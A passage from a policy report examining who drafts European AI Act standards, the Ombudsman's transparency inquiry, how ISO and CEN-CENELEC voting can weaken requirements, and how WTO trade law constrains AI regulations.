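The grants total about €4.2 million a year and must cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, not only AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU money offsets most of these groups' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the skills it demands and the way the standards bodies are run. Other groups also take part in JTC 21, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The Commission says JTC 21 has far more experts in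 law and fundamental rights than other work on product safety does.

The most important of these posts is the chair of Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard, and is responsible for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. SBS, which is publicly funded, therefore chairs the drafting of some of the main standards for the AI Act, but it represents businesses. A small firm may resent Microsoft's influence and still want a standard with fewer tests, since it has fewer people to run them.

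The four organisations have much less access to SC 42, whose texts JTC 21 often adopts or adapts. Dornier pointed out that their European status does not automatically admit them to ISO and IEC committees, and that following both European and international work would take double the resources. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, nobody who writes the inclusiveness newsletter could attend, so ETUC had to report on it from the meeting documents, whereas a company with staff on both committees could ask a colleague.

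### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory followed up its report in May 2025 by asking the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to keep the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. In August the Commission replied to the May request, saying it held no document showing the affiliations.

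The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and sought to inspect documents, including a list of committee members and their employers. She noted that the committee would have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, and she found this hard to reconcile with recent rulings of the EU's highest court.

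The Commission answered on 12 February 2026, now accepting that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. It said that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It would assess every finished standard before giving it legal effect, and member states and the European Parliament could object afterwards.

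The Commission refused to apply the expert-group rules. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission argued would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them the expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against the conflict-of-interest rule but not against publishing affiliations, since a Microsoft engineer can draft just as well when the engineer's employer is public. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

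The Commission also argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Outsiders can comment on each draft during a public enquiry, or join their national body and ask for access. The problem with the legal argument is that the discussion that shapes a standard is over by the time the standard gains legal effect.

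In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, Anjinho said the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and supports participation, but important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. She noted that the court had ruled on access to finished standards but had left open whether the public could see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

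The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

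Both sides can quote this decision, but it does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so her finding means only that the Commission did its job properly.

A change in the law could do more than her suggestions. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standards that includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that it would also widen participation for smaller firms and cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. These aims may conflict, because an organisation with one specialist finds it harder to keep up when a committee meets more often. In Small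 Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business groups welcome the proposal's objectives but call for a stronger voice for small firms.

### The case for industry expertise

Committees need the people who build AI systems because those people know which failures turn up after release, which tests a developer can cheat and what a test costs. For example, the cut-in formula for automated cars depends on braking and sensor delay, and carmakers have much of the best data on both. A committee of lawyers and campaigners alone might ask for a failure rate that no test can confirm.

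Companies are also the main users of the standards, as the European Commission points out. If they find a standard unworkable, they can ignore it, and it will protect nobody. Companies don't always want weak rules, either. A large developer that already runs thorough tests may welcome a rule that makes them compulsory for its smaller rivals.

Expertise counts for less when the question is how much harm to accept. An engineer can measure the gap between the rates at which a hiring program shortlists men and women, but that skill does not confer the authority to decide how large the gap may be. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary on the standards bodies' role in the AI Act, describes two options for the committees, both with problems. They can settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with opposed interests, which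 may be impossible. This suggests that industry experts should lead on designing tests, while legislators or regulators should set the limits wherever the choice is mainly about values.

### What would show capture

Capture means that the parties a rule is meant to bind control how it is made. To prove it, someone would have to connect a party's interest to a change in the text. Suppose a draft limits the rate at which chatbots give wrong doses to 0.1%, a developer whose chatbot fails more often asks for "an appropriate rate", and the published standard uses those words. An outsider who had both versions, the developer's comment and the committee's reasons could make a serious case for capture. Even then, the developer might have been right to object, for example if the proposed test would have failed most good chatbots. A pattern of such changes across many clauses would be more convincing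 than any single change.

Corporate Europe Observatory does not document a change of this kind. Its evidence on influence comes mostly from interviews, many of them anonymous, and its closest example is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said the United States and large technology companies pushed hard to use that standard as the AI Act's quality management system. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 also edited JTC 21's project on the subject. Other experts thought the standard fitted the Act poorly, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest.

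The companies did not get the standard they had reportedly wanted, so if this was an attempt at capture, it failed. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on a European draft in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. ANEC had contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Unanimous agreement does not prove that the text is strong, since everyone can also agree on a weak one.

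The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies wanted such delays. A good-faith disagreement would also have taken time, and the interviews don't show whether the delay was deliberate.

Two other accusations by the same expert are weaker than they seem. The expert said lobbying is why ISO and IEC standards on AI often contain only recommendations. SC 42's catalogue is consistent with that, but a lack of agreed methods could also explain it, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard the companies favoured, contains many requirements. The expert also criticised SC 42's definition of risk. The committee took that definition from general business management, so the technology companies did not invent it, although they may have been glad to keep it.

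Sebastian Hallensleben, then the chair of JTC 21, came closer to confirming the general worry about industry control. He said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. His remarks don't establish whether they get what they want. The evidence as a whole shows that large companies have more people, more time and more of the key posts than anyone else, and that some of them have pushed for weaker or more familiar texts, but it does not show that they control the outcome.

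The lack of proof that industry controls the committees is not very reassuring, because the documents that could supply it are confidential. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to leave the bodies that cooperate in their work. Their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else took part, or for whom they work, when they use what they heard outside the official minutes. A participant who watched a company weaken a clause could break the rules by publishing the evidence. For EN 18286, which is now finished, CEN and CENELEC could release the comments on each draft, the employer of each person who made them and the committee's answers, so that outsiders could check whether the requests that weakened the text came mainly from the companies that have to follow it.

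## How a clause is drafted, voted on and weakened

Suppose a national standards body wants an international standard to contain the medical chatbot clause, which bars release unless testing shows, with 95% confidence, a wrong-dose rate below 0.1%. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, the clause has to get through expert drafting, a round of national comments and up to two votes on the text.

| Stage | What happens | What a participant can do to the clause |
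|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote for 8 to 12 weeks on starting the project. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and in a larger committee at least five must promise experts | Define the scope so that it excludes the subject |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Propose, replace or delete wording |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Ask for any change; the committee must answer every comment |
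| Enquiry | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Vote no, or vote yes and attach comments |
| Approval | All national bodies vote for six weeks on the final draft | Accept or reject the whole text |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Nothing |

A delegate who notices during the committee stage that "shall" has become "should" can ask for the old verb back, but one who first notices it in the final draft can only vote against the entire standard. The rules forbid technical changes to a final draft and do not allow a yes vote with conditions. The chair can omit the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes skips the final draft and goes straight to publication.

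A vote against a draft counts only if the national body gives technical reasons. A delegation that is mainly worried about the cost of a test will therefore argue that the test is unreliable, and the test may in fact be unreliable.

Deadlines also give everyone on the committee a reason to drop a disputed clause. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so a dispute over one clause can end the whole project. But they pause the countdown while laboratories compare results on a proposed test. If the objection to the chatbot clause is that two laboratories might disagree, the committee has time to check whether they do.

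### What counts as consensus

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objector represents an important part of those interests and whether the opposition is sustained. If both are true, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but they need not succeed, and under the rules sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". They can record the objection and carry on, and the objector can appeal. If it is doubtful whether members agree on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle it.

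CEN and CENELEC use much the same principle. Under Part 2 of their Internal Regulations (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), the chair first seeks unanimity, then consensus. In case of doubt, the committee can decide by majority while recording who still objects.

A single company or country therefore has no formal power to remove the 0.1% limit. Its informal influence depends on the chair, who may prefer a weaker clause this month to a strong one after another year of meetings.

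### How ten votes can defeat 26

To be approved, an International Standard needs at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Abstentions don't count in either calculation.

Suppose that 36 participating members vote and nobody else does, with 26 in favour and 10 against. The 72% support is enough, but the text fails because 28% opposition is too much. If one of the ten voted in favour instead, opposition would be exactly a quarter and the text would pass.

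Abstentions make it easier to block a text. If 12 of the 36 abstain, seven votes against (29% of the 24 cast) are enough to block it, even though the other 17 (71%) support it.

The one-quarter limit on opposition applies to all national votes, including, as ISO points out, those of countries that took no part in the drafting. Four yes votes from such countries would let the text with 26 votes for and 10 against pass, by reducing the opposition from 10 out of 36 to 10 out of 40. Countries that have never sent an expert can also defeat a text that the committee supports.

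The committee can revise a failed draft or put it to a vote as a Technical Specification, which needs approval from two thirds of the participating members that vote but has no separate limit on opposing votes. The 26–10 text would pass, so the chatbot clause could keep its exact wording, including "shall", though not in an International Standard. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority, but it could not include the clause as a requirement.

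### How Europe counts votes

European drafts follow a similar path. At least five members have to commit to a project, and a working group drafts the text. The committee then sends it to a 12-week Enquiry, which combines a vote with public comment. Anyone in a member country can comment, including people who do not belong to the national standards body. An eight-week Formal Vote on the final text normally follows.

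CEN, which handled the votes on the quality management standard EN 18286, gives large countries more weight. A text needs at least 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of a weighted vote.

EU law adds another condition for standards that the European Commission has requested. Since July 2023, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) has reserved decisions on these standards for the national bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). According to its preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, this is because the decisions should take account of the EU's interests, policy objectives and values, and of the public interest.

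CEN and CENELEC count each vote twice, once for all 34 member countries and once for the 29 that belong to the European Economic Area. If the 29 approve a text, it passes regardless of the full count. If only the full count is positive, then under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* the matter goes to the committee and then to the technical boards, where the 29 make the final decision. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia can still draft and comment, but their votes cannot decide the result. The rule depends on the national body's country, so it does not affect a non-European company whose staff sit on the German or Irish committee.

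If all 29 countries vote, Germany, France and the Netherlands can together block a requested standard that the other 26 support, because they have about 37% of the population. The 14 smallest countries can also block one, even though they have less than a tenth of the population, because their opposition would leave only 15 of 29 votes in favour, or 52%.

The result matters more than it would in ISO, whose members can choose whether to adopt an international standard. CEN and CENELEC members must publish a European standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. During drafting, a "standstill" rule stops them from publishing new national standards on the subject without permission. Afterwards, a national standard may not add requirements within the scope of the European one. A country facing an urgent safety problem can propose an amendment, which the European bodies must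 deal with within four months. This system largely prevents fragmentation among national standards, but when a committee weakens a clause, it does so for every country that must adopt the text. A national body that wanted a 0.1% limit cannot restore it in its own standard.

### How a requirement loses force

A committee rarely needs to delete a clause to weaken it. The following invented edits would each leave the subject of wrong doses in the standard:

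| Change | Before | After | What the provider can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | The provider "shall" run the test | The provider "should" run the test | Skip the test and claim to conform |
| Limit | "Fewer than 0.1%" wrong doses | An "appropriately low" rate | Choose its own limit |
| Test | The method is in the main text | The method is in an informative annex | Use an easier test |
| Definition | A dose outside the range in a reference work | A dose more than twice the maximum | Stop counting smaller errors and all underdoses |
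| Timing | A separate limit for lethal errors | A later document will deal with lethal errors | Sell the product in the meantime |

Moving the test to an informative annex, which providers don't have to follow, is perhaps the hardest change to notice, because the 0.1% limit is still there. A provider might then ask 300 questions instead of 2,995. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose 0.5% of the time, five times the limit, has about a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a wrong dose, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so over 2,995.

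Each of these edits can also have an honest reason. A committee may doubt that the test works for all languages, or may find that it set the limit without evidence. Edits that replace a number with an adjective deserve the most suspicion, because they leave later readers no figure to correct.

In December 2025 ETUC reported that the working group on risk management for the AI Act standards had set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner. It deferred the catalogue to a separate project planned for 2026. The group was under real time pressure, as it was still completing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft. A later list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité included a planned checklist for AI risk management, apparently the same project, as a Technical Report. If it stays a Technical Report, a provider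 will be able to ignore it and still conform. A provider must assess risks under the main standard either way, but a binding list would have made it harder to overlook a risk.

It is harder to find out how EN 18286 changed between its public draft and its final text. The preview on iTeh includes the scope statement from October 2025, which covers the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope statement, which StandICT.eu also reproduces, omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems and is not specific to any sector.

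The committee may have dropped the missing word to bring the scope closer to the law, since the AI Act asks for a system that ensures compliance, while continual improvement is a traditional aim of ISO management standards. The new sentence resembles one in the scope that JTC 21 approved for its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which suggests that the committee was aligning its documents. The word "primarily" does not exclude anyone. Neither change shows whether a requirement became weaker.

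The draft's contents list includes a separate informative (non-binding) annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights. The main text could still require consultation and leave only the method to the annex, and JTC 21 may never have planned to make the method binding. An outsider would need the earlier working drafts to find out, and those are confidential.

### Why vague wording wins votes

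A hypothetical vote shows how the voting rules can weaken a limit. Suppose that 12 of 36 delegations want a limit of 0.1% but would accept a weaker one. Another 12 would accept nothing stricter than 0.5%, 6 would accept nothing stricter than 1%, and the last 6 oppose any number. If all 36 vote, the text needs 27 votes to pass. The strictest limit that can pass is 1%, by 30 votes to 6, whereas 0.5% would have passed under a simple majority. The result is weaker than most delegations wanted, but the text still contains a limit because the committee can outvote the six that oppose one.

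This assumes that the strict delegations would prefer a 1% limit to none. If four of them consider it dangerous to endorse one wrong dose in a hundred, they will also vote no, and the text will fail with 26 votes for and 10 against. The editor can then propose "an appropriate rate". The strict delegations can read it as 0.1% and the lax ones as 2%, so all 36 can vote for it, which leaves companies and their auditors to decide what rate is appropriate.

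Research on internet standards supports parts of this picture. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. The task force's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a large business. To test whether harder technical problems explained the delay, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents from the same organisation that only gave information. If technical difficulty were the whole cause, commercial participation should have slowed both kinds of document alike. Simcoe linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would gain from them.

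If this holds for AI, binding clauses will take longer than advice on the same subject, and a committee with a fixed deadline will be tempted to turn its binding clauses into advice. SC 42's catalogue and the delays in JTC 21 fit this prediction but do not test it, because binding clauses on AI are also technically harder to write.

The comparison with the internet has limits. Two companies that disagree over a communication protocol both lose if no protocol appears, because their products cannot connect, but a company facing a new safety duty may benefit from delaying the standard. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support tools, so each month of disagreement in the committee could have given companies another month without the duties. The amending law of 2026 then postponed the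 duties to fixed dates.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli draw on surveys of companies in the United States and Europe to argue that good information and early involvement matter more than formal votes in deciding who wins these negotiations. In their account, countries whose companies agree on one position at home, through a single national body, do better in ISO and IEC than countries with many competing standards organisations. Büthe and Mattli considered the European system better suited to this than the American one.

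Büthe and Mattli's argument helps explain how a strong requirement could succeed. If a national committee arrives at the first meeting with a complete draft, test data and allies, the other committees have to argue against the number it proposed. A consumer group that first sees the text at the public enquiry has to persuade a committee to reopen a settled question. However, Büthe and Mattli wrote before the AI standards committees existed. In AI, market power may still outweigh good organisation, since most of the best-known developers are American.

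### The October 2025 shortcut

The Commission wanted the AI Act standards well before the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but by 2025 CEN and CENELEC expected the first ones only in the second half of 2026. According to slides in the files of the Council of the European Union, the delay came from technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission officials later mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

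The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, responded in two steps. On 30 September 2025 they postponed new JTC 21 projects that the Commission had not requested. Between 14 and 16 October they adopted what they called exceptional measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes:

1. A small group of already active experts would finish six late drafts, leaving the full working groups only final comments.
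2. If a draft won its Enquiry vote, it could go to publication without a Formal Vote. The committee would deal with the comments from the Enquiry in the next version, on which it would start work immediately after publication.

The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). These are among the subjects where people disagree most about how much harm to accept.

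Leaders of several of the projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports their argument that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. Other drafters warned that the measures could "seriously harm" standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the drafts would still go to the working groups and to a public Enquiry.

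Whether the shortcut broke the rules is debatable. The Internal Regulations already let a committee skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. They also require the committee to evaluate each comment and decide what to do about it. A committee that postpones every comment to the next edition arguably follows the letter of both rules. But the exception seems meant for drafts that needed no changes, and the October measure applied it to drafts written in a hurry.

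The measure also changes how a national body should vote. Suppose one supports most of a draft but wants a bias test moved from an informative annex into the main text. Ordinarily, it would vote yes, send a comment and expect an answer before the Formal Vote. Under the October measure, that comment cannot affect the first edition. To get the change in time, it has to vote no and find enough allies to defeat the whole draft.

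Consumer groups and trade unions lose more, because they have no vote. A presentation by CEN-CENELEC (2026) lists commenting at the Enquiry and during the Formal Vote among their rights. Their main loss is the revision between the two votes, when a union's comment could still change a clause. Losing the chance to comment during the Formal Vote matters less, since the text is closed to technical changes by then.

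The boards still had a reasonable case, because without a standard providers would have had only the Act's general wording to follow, and an imperfect standard can be revised. The Commission also told JTC 21's meeting in November 2025 that it would move its own check earlier and assess every requested standard before the Enquiry, while the committee can still change it. ETUC reported that the Commission had already found that the cybersecurity draft needed improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, and that the drafting team was rewriting it. Such a check could catch places where the word "appropriate" had replaced a number, even if a small group wrote the draft.

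EN 18286, the first draft to reach the Enquiry, apparently did not use the shortcut. Its Enquiry closed in January 2026, and iTeh records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June. The vote fits the ordinary rule, since the committee had changed at least the scope after the Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. The Luxembourg list, compiled later, still shows the risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as in development.

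## Writing a requirement that trade law allows

Europe wrote EN 18286 although an international standard on much the same subject, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. A government that uses its own rule instead of an international standard can face a complaint from any country whose companies have to follow that rule. Most such complaints rest on the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), which since 1995 has limited how members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may regulate products.

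A regulator can pass a rule without the WTO's permission. But if another member objects and talks fail, a WTO panel can examine the rule. A government that loses must change the rule or risk retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports.

### Whether the agreement covers AI rules

The TBT Agreement covers goods, and its strictest duties concern technical regulations. As Azevedo (2024) explains in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, the WTO's Appellate Body held in disputes over asbestos and sardines that a rule counts as a technical regulation only if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product, and is compulsory.

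A law that limits medical chatbots to a 0.1% rate of wrong doses meets all three conditions. Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, is harder to classify because it regulates the company rather than its product. The agreement also covers production methods, but only if they relate to a product's characteristics, and the Appellate Body has not settled how close that relation must be. In 2014 it decided that an EU ban on seal products, whose exceptions depended on who had hunted the seal and why, did not lay down product characteristics.

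Software can also be hard to classify. A chatbot built into a hospital device is part of a good, but a chatbot on a website looks more like a service, and services fall under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) examines the AI Act mainly under GATS. If the Act kept an AI service out of a market that the EU has promised to open, the EU would have to show that the restriction was necessary for an aim such as safety or public morals. Sekine considers necessity the hardest condition to meet but concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO rules.

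The TBT Agreement requires governments to base their rules on international standards, while GATS only requires a panel to take account of the international standards that a country already applies. A country that wanted to hold the EU to ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore first have to show that the AI in question is a good and so falls under the TBT Agreement.

In the TBT Committee, members discuss each other's rules. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, found that governments used to answer some complaints there about digital rules by denying that the agreement applied, but have not done so recently. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the committee in November 2021. That was not an admission that the agreement applies, and the EU could still argue that it does not in a formal dispute.

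### Discrimination: the clove cigarette case

Under Article 2.1, a technical regulation must not treat imported products less favourably than similar domestic products or similar products from another country. The leading case is *US – Clove Cigarettes*. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, fruit and chocolate because they attracted young smokers, but exempted menthol. American companies made nearly all the menthol cigarettes sold in the country, and Indonesia, which supplied most of the clove ones, complained.

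The Appellate Body ruled for Indonesia in 2012. It found that clove and menthol cigarettes competed closely enough to count as similar, and that the ban harmed the Indonesian product. A rule that harms imports can still be lawful if the harm comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction, so the United States had to justify exempting menthol. It argued that a menthol ban would burden the health system with millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded because those smokers could have switched to ordinary cigarettes, which contain the same addictive nicotine.

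The United States also lost because it had given exporters three months to adapt instead of the usual six. The strictness of the ban was not a reason for the loss, since the panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban was unnecessary and Indonesia did not appeal that finding. Congress could have kept clove cigarettes off the market by banning menthol too.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose a country limits wrong doses to 0.1% but exempts the chatbots already installed in its public hospitals, and domestic companies made nearly all of those chatbots. Replacing them would be expensive, but patients face the same danger from an old chatbot as from a new one, so the exemption would be much harder to defend than the limit.

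### Necessity and the choice of how much risk to accept

Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, given the risks of not achieving it. The aims it lists include national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting human health or safety and the environment. The list is open, so a government can add an aim such as preventing discrimination in hiring.

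A panel looks at how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much trade it restricts, and how serious the harm would be without it. It then usually compares the rule with alternatives. The complaining country has to name an alternative that restricts trade less, protects people equally well, and is reasonably available.

A foreign developer might propose a 1% limit on wrong doses as an alternative to a 0.1% limit. The 1% limit would restrict trade less, but it should fail as an alternative because it would not protect people as well. At a million dosing questions a day, a chatbot just inside the 1% limit would give about 10,000 wrong doses, compared with about 1,000 for one just inside the 0.1% limit. The agreement's preamble says that a country may protect health "at the levels it considers appropriate", and the Appellate Body has read Article 2.2 in that light.

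The complaint would be stronger if the law made foreign developers repeat their tests in a domestic laboratory. If a foreign laboratory can ask the same 2,995 questions equally well, accepting its report would protect patients just as much and restrict trade less. The way a government checks compliance with its limit is therefore more likely to violate trade law than the limit itself.

Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes shows how strict a health rule can be under trade law. The law removed nearly all branding from packs in 2012, and several tobacco-producing countries argued that Australia could have raised taxes or the minimum purchase age instead. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected their claims in 2018, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld that result in 2020. But Australia had a large body of research behind its law, and few AI regulators could yet produce anything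 similar.

### International standards and the burden of proof

Article 2.4 requires governments to use an international standard, or its relevant parts, as a basis for their technical regulations if the standard exists or is nearly finished. They are exempt if the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means for the fulfilment of the legitimate objectives pursued".

*EC – Sardines* settled much of what this means. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, found mainly around Europe, to be sold as "sardines". Peru caught a related Pacific species. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body for food standards, had adopted a standard that let sellers call such fish "X sardines", where X could be a country or region, for example. Peru wanted its exporters to be able to use such a name.

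The Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002. The European rule contradicted the Codex standard, so it could not have been based on that standard. The Europeans objected that the standard might not have had consensus support, but the Appellate Body held that a document can count as a standard without consensus, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

The ruling on the burden of proof matters most for AI. The panel had required the Europeans to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the standard was both effective and appropriate. Peru did so, because shoppers can tell from a label reading "Peruvian sardines" what they are buying. A complaining country would find it much harder to prove that an AI management standard with no error limit protects patients as well as a law that sets one.

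A document can have "international" in its title without counting as an international standard under trade law. In *US – Tuna II*, Mexico challenged the US conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". Mexican boats often found tuna by following dolphins and setting nets around them, and tuna caught this way could not carry the label even if no dolphin died. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition in a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which allowed the label if no dolphins were killed or seriously injured.

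The Appellate Body disagreed in 2012. An international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but a country could join the regional agreement only if the existing parties decided to invite it. Azevedo notes that, to meet this requirement, the invitation would have had to follow automatically once a country expressed interest.

Even the strictest safety standard would fail this test if a club of AI laboratories or a few like-minded governments wrote it. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) called for a coalition of like-minded partners to move faster on AI safety. Such a coalition could write good rules for its members, but other countries would have no duty to use them.

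### The six principles

To decide what "open" meant, the Appellate Body relied on six principles that the TBT Committee adopted in 2000 for bodies that write international standards.

| Principle | What it asks for | How ISO, IEC and SC 42 compare |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice of new work and time for written comments | They list projects publicly, but many working documents are confidential |
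| Openness | Membership open to bodies from all WTO members, at every stage | National bodies can join, though few developing countries take part |
| Impartiality and consensus | No privilege for one supplier, country or region; an effort to reconcile opposing views | The rules require consensus, but companies have more people and time |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet real regulatory and market needs, based on performance where possible | SC 42 has published no document built around a limit on a system |
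| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | SC 42 has formal links with sector committees |
| Development dimension | Practical help for developing countries to take part | Azevedo finds little representation from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia |

Poor attendance probably does not disqualify SC 42's standards, because the ruling in *Tuna II* depended on whether countries had the right to join, not on how many did. The table also shows that the principles favour performance-based requirements. Likewise, under Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement, governments must, where appropriate, write technical regulations in terms of a product's performance instead of its design. A 0.1% limit on wrong doses fits that preference better than a rule that prescribes a particular neural network.

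### What a regulator gains by following the international text

Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that a technical regulation doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues an aim named in Article 2.2 and is in accordance with a relevant international standard. The complainant can still rebut this presumption.

In the Australian tobacco case, the panel held that a government claiming the safe harbour has to prove that it meets the conditions, and that being "in accordance with" a standard requires a closer match than using the standard as a basis. A country could therefore satisfy Article 2.4 by building on an international standard but not qualify for the safe harbour because it added stricter clauses.

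The list of named aims includes health and safety but not fundamental rights, which creates a gap for some AI rules. Unless a government could tie its limits on bias in hiring software to an aim on the list, it would have to defend them without the presumption, even if it copied an international standard word for word. Azevedo suggests that the AI Act might qualify because the EU's notification mentioned consumer protection, deceptive practices and human health or safety. That seems right for a medical device, but less so for a program that ranks job applicants.

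Article 2.9 adds a duty to notify other members of a proposed technical regulation if the regulation could significantly affect trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the proposal departs from one. The government must publish a notice, send the proposal to the other members while it can still change the text, and take their comments into account. The TBT Committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. If South Korea's ministry turned its general duty to reduce risk into a numerical limit, it would probably have to notify other members of that limit too.

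Under these rules, a government that copies a weak international standard on health or safety gains a presumption in its favour, while one that goes further has to notify, explain and perhaps defend its choice. Over time this could pull national rules towards what the international committee was able to agree on. For AI, the pull is still slight on limits, where it would matter most, because SC 42 has published none that a national limit could contradict.

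### Could a country make the EU use ISO/IEC 42001?

A WTO member bringing a case against the AI Act under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement would first argue that ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the EU settled on its own requirements. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. ISO and IEC are also open to national bodies from all over the world, unlike the dolphin agreement. The EU itself notified the Act under the TBT Agreement.

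The complaining country would then point to the words "or the relevant parts of them". Even if ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything in Article 17, the EU could have adopted the standard's clauses on leadership, planning and internal audit and added the missing duties. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 now has to study a second standard and perhaps pay for a second audit. Sekine, too, thinks the quality management duty could be an onerous barrier for foreign providers.

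The EU would first argue that Article 17 is not a technical regulation, because it describes how a company works and not what its product is like. The seal case gives this argument some support. But the definition of a technical regulation includes administrative provisions that go with product requirements, and a quality system meant to keep dangerous AI off the market is more closely related to the product than the hunter's identity was in the seal case. A panel could also treat the quality system as part of conformity assessment, where Article 5.4 imposes a similar duty to use international guides. The defence might succeed, but the EU would be unwise to depend on it.

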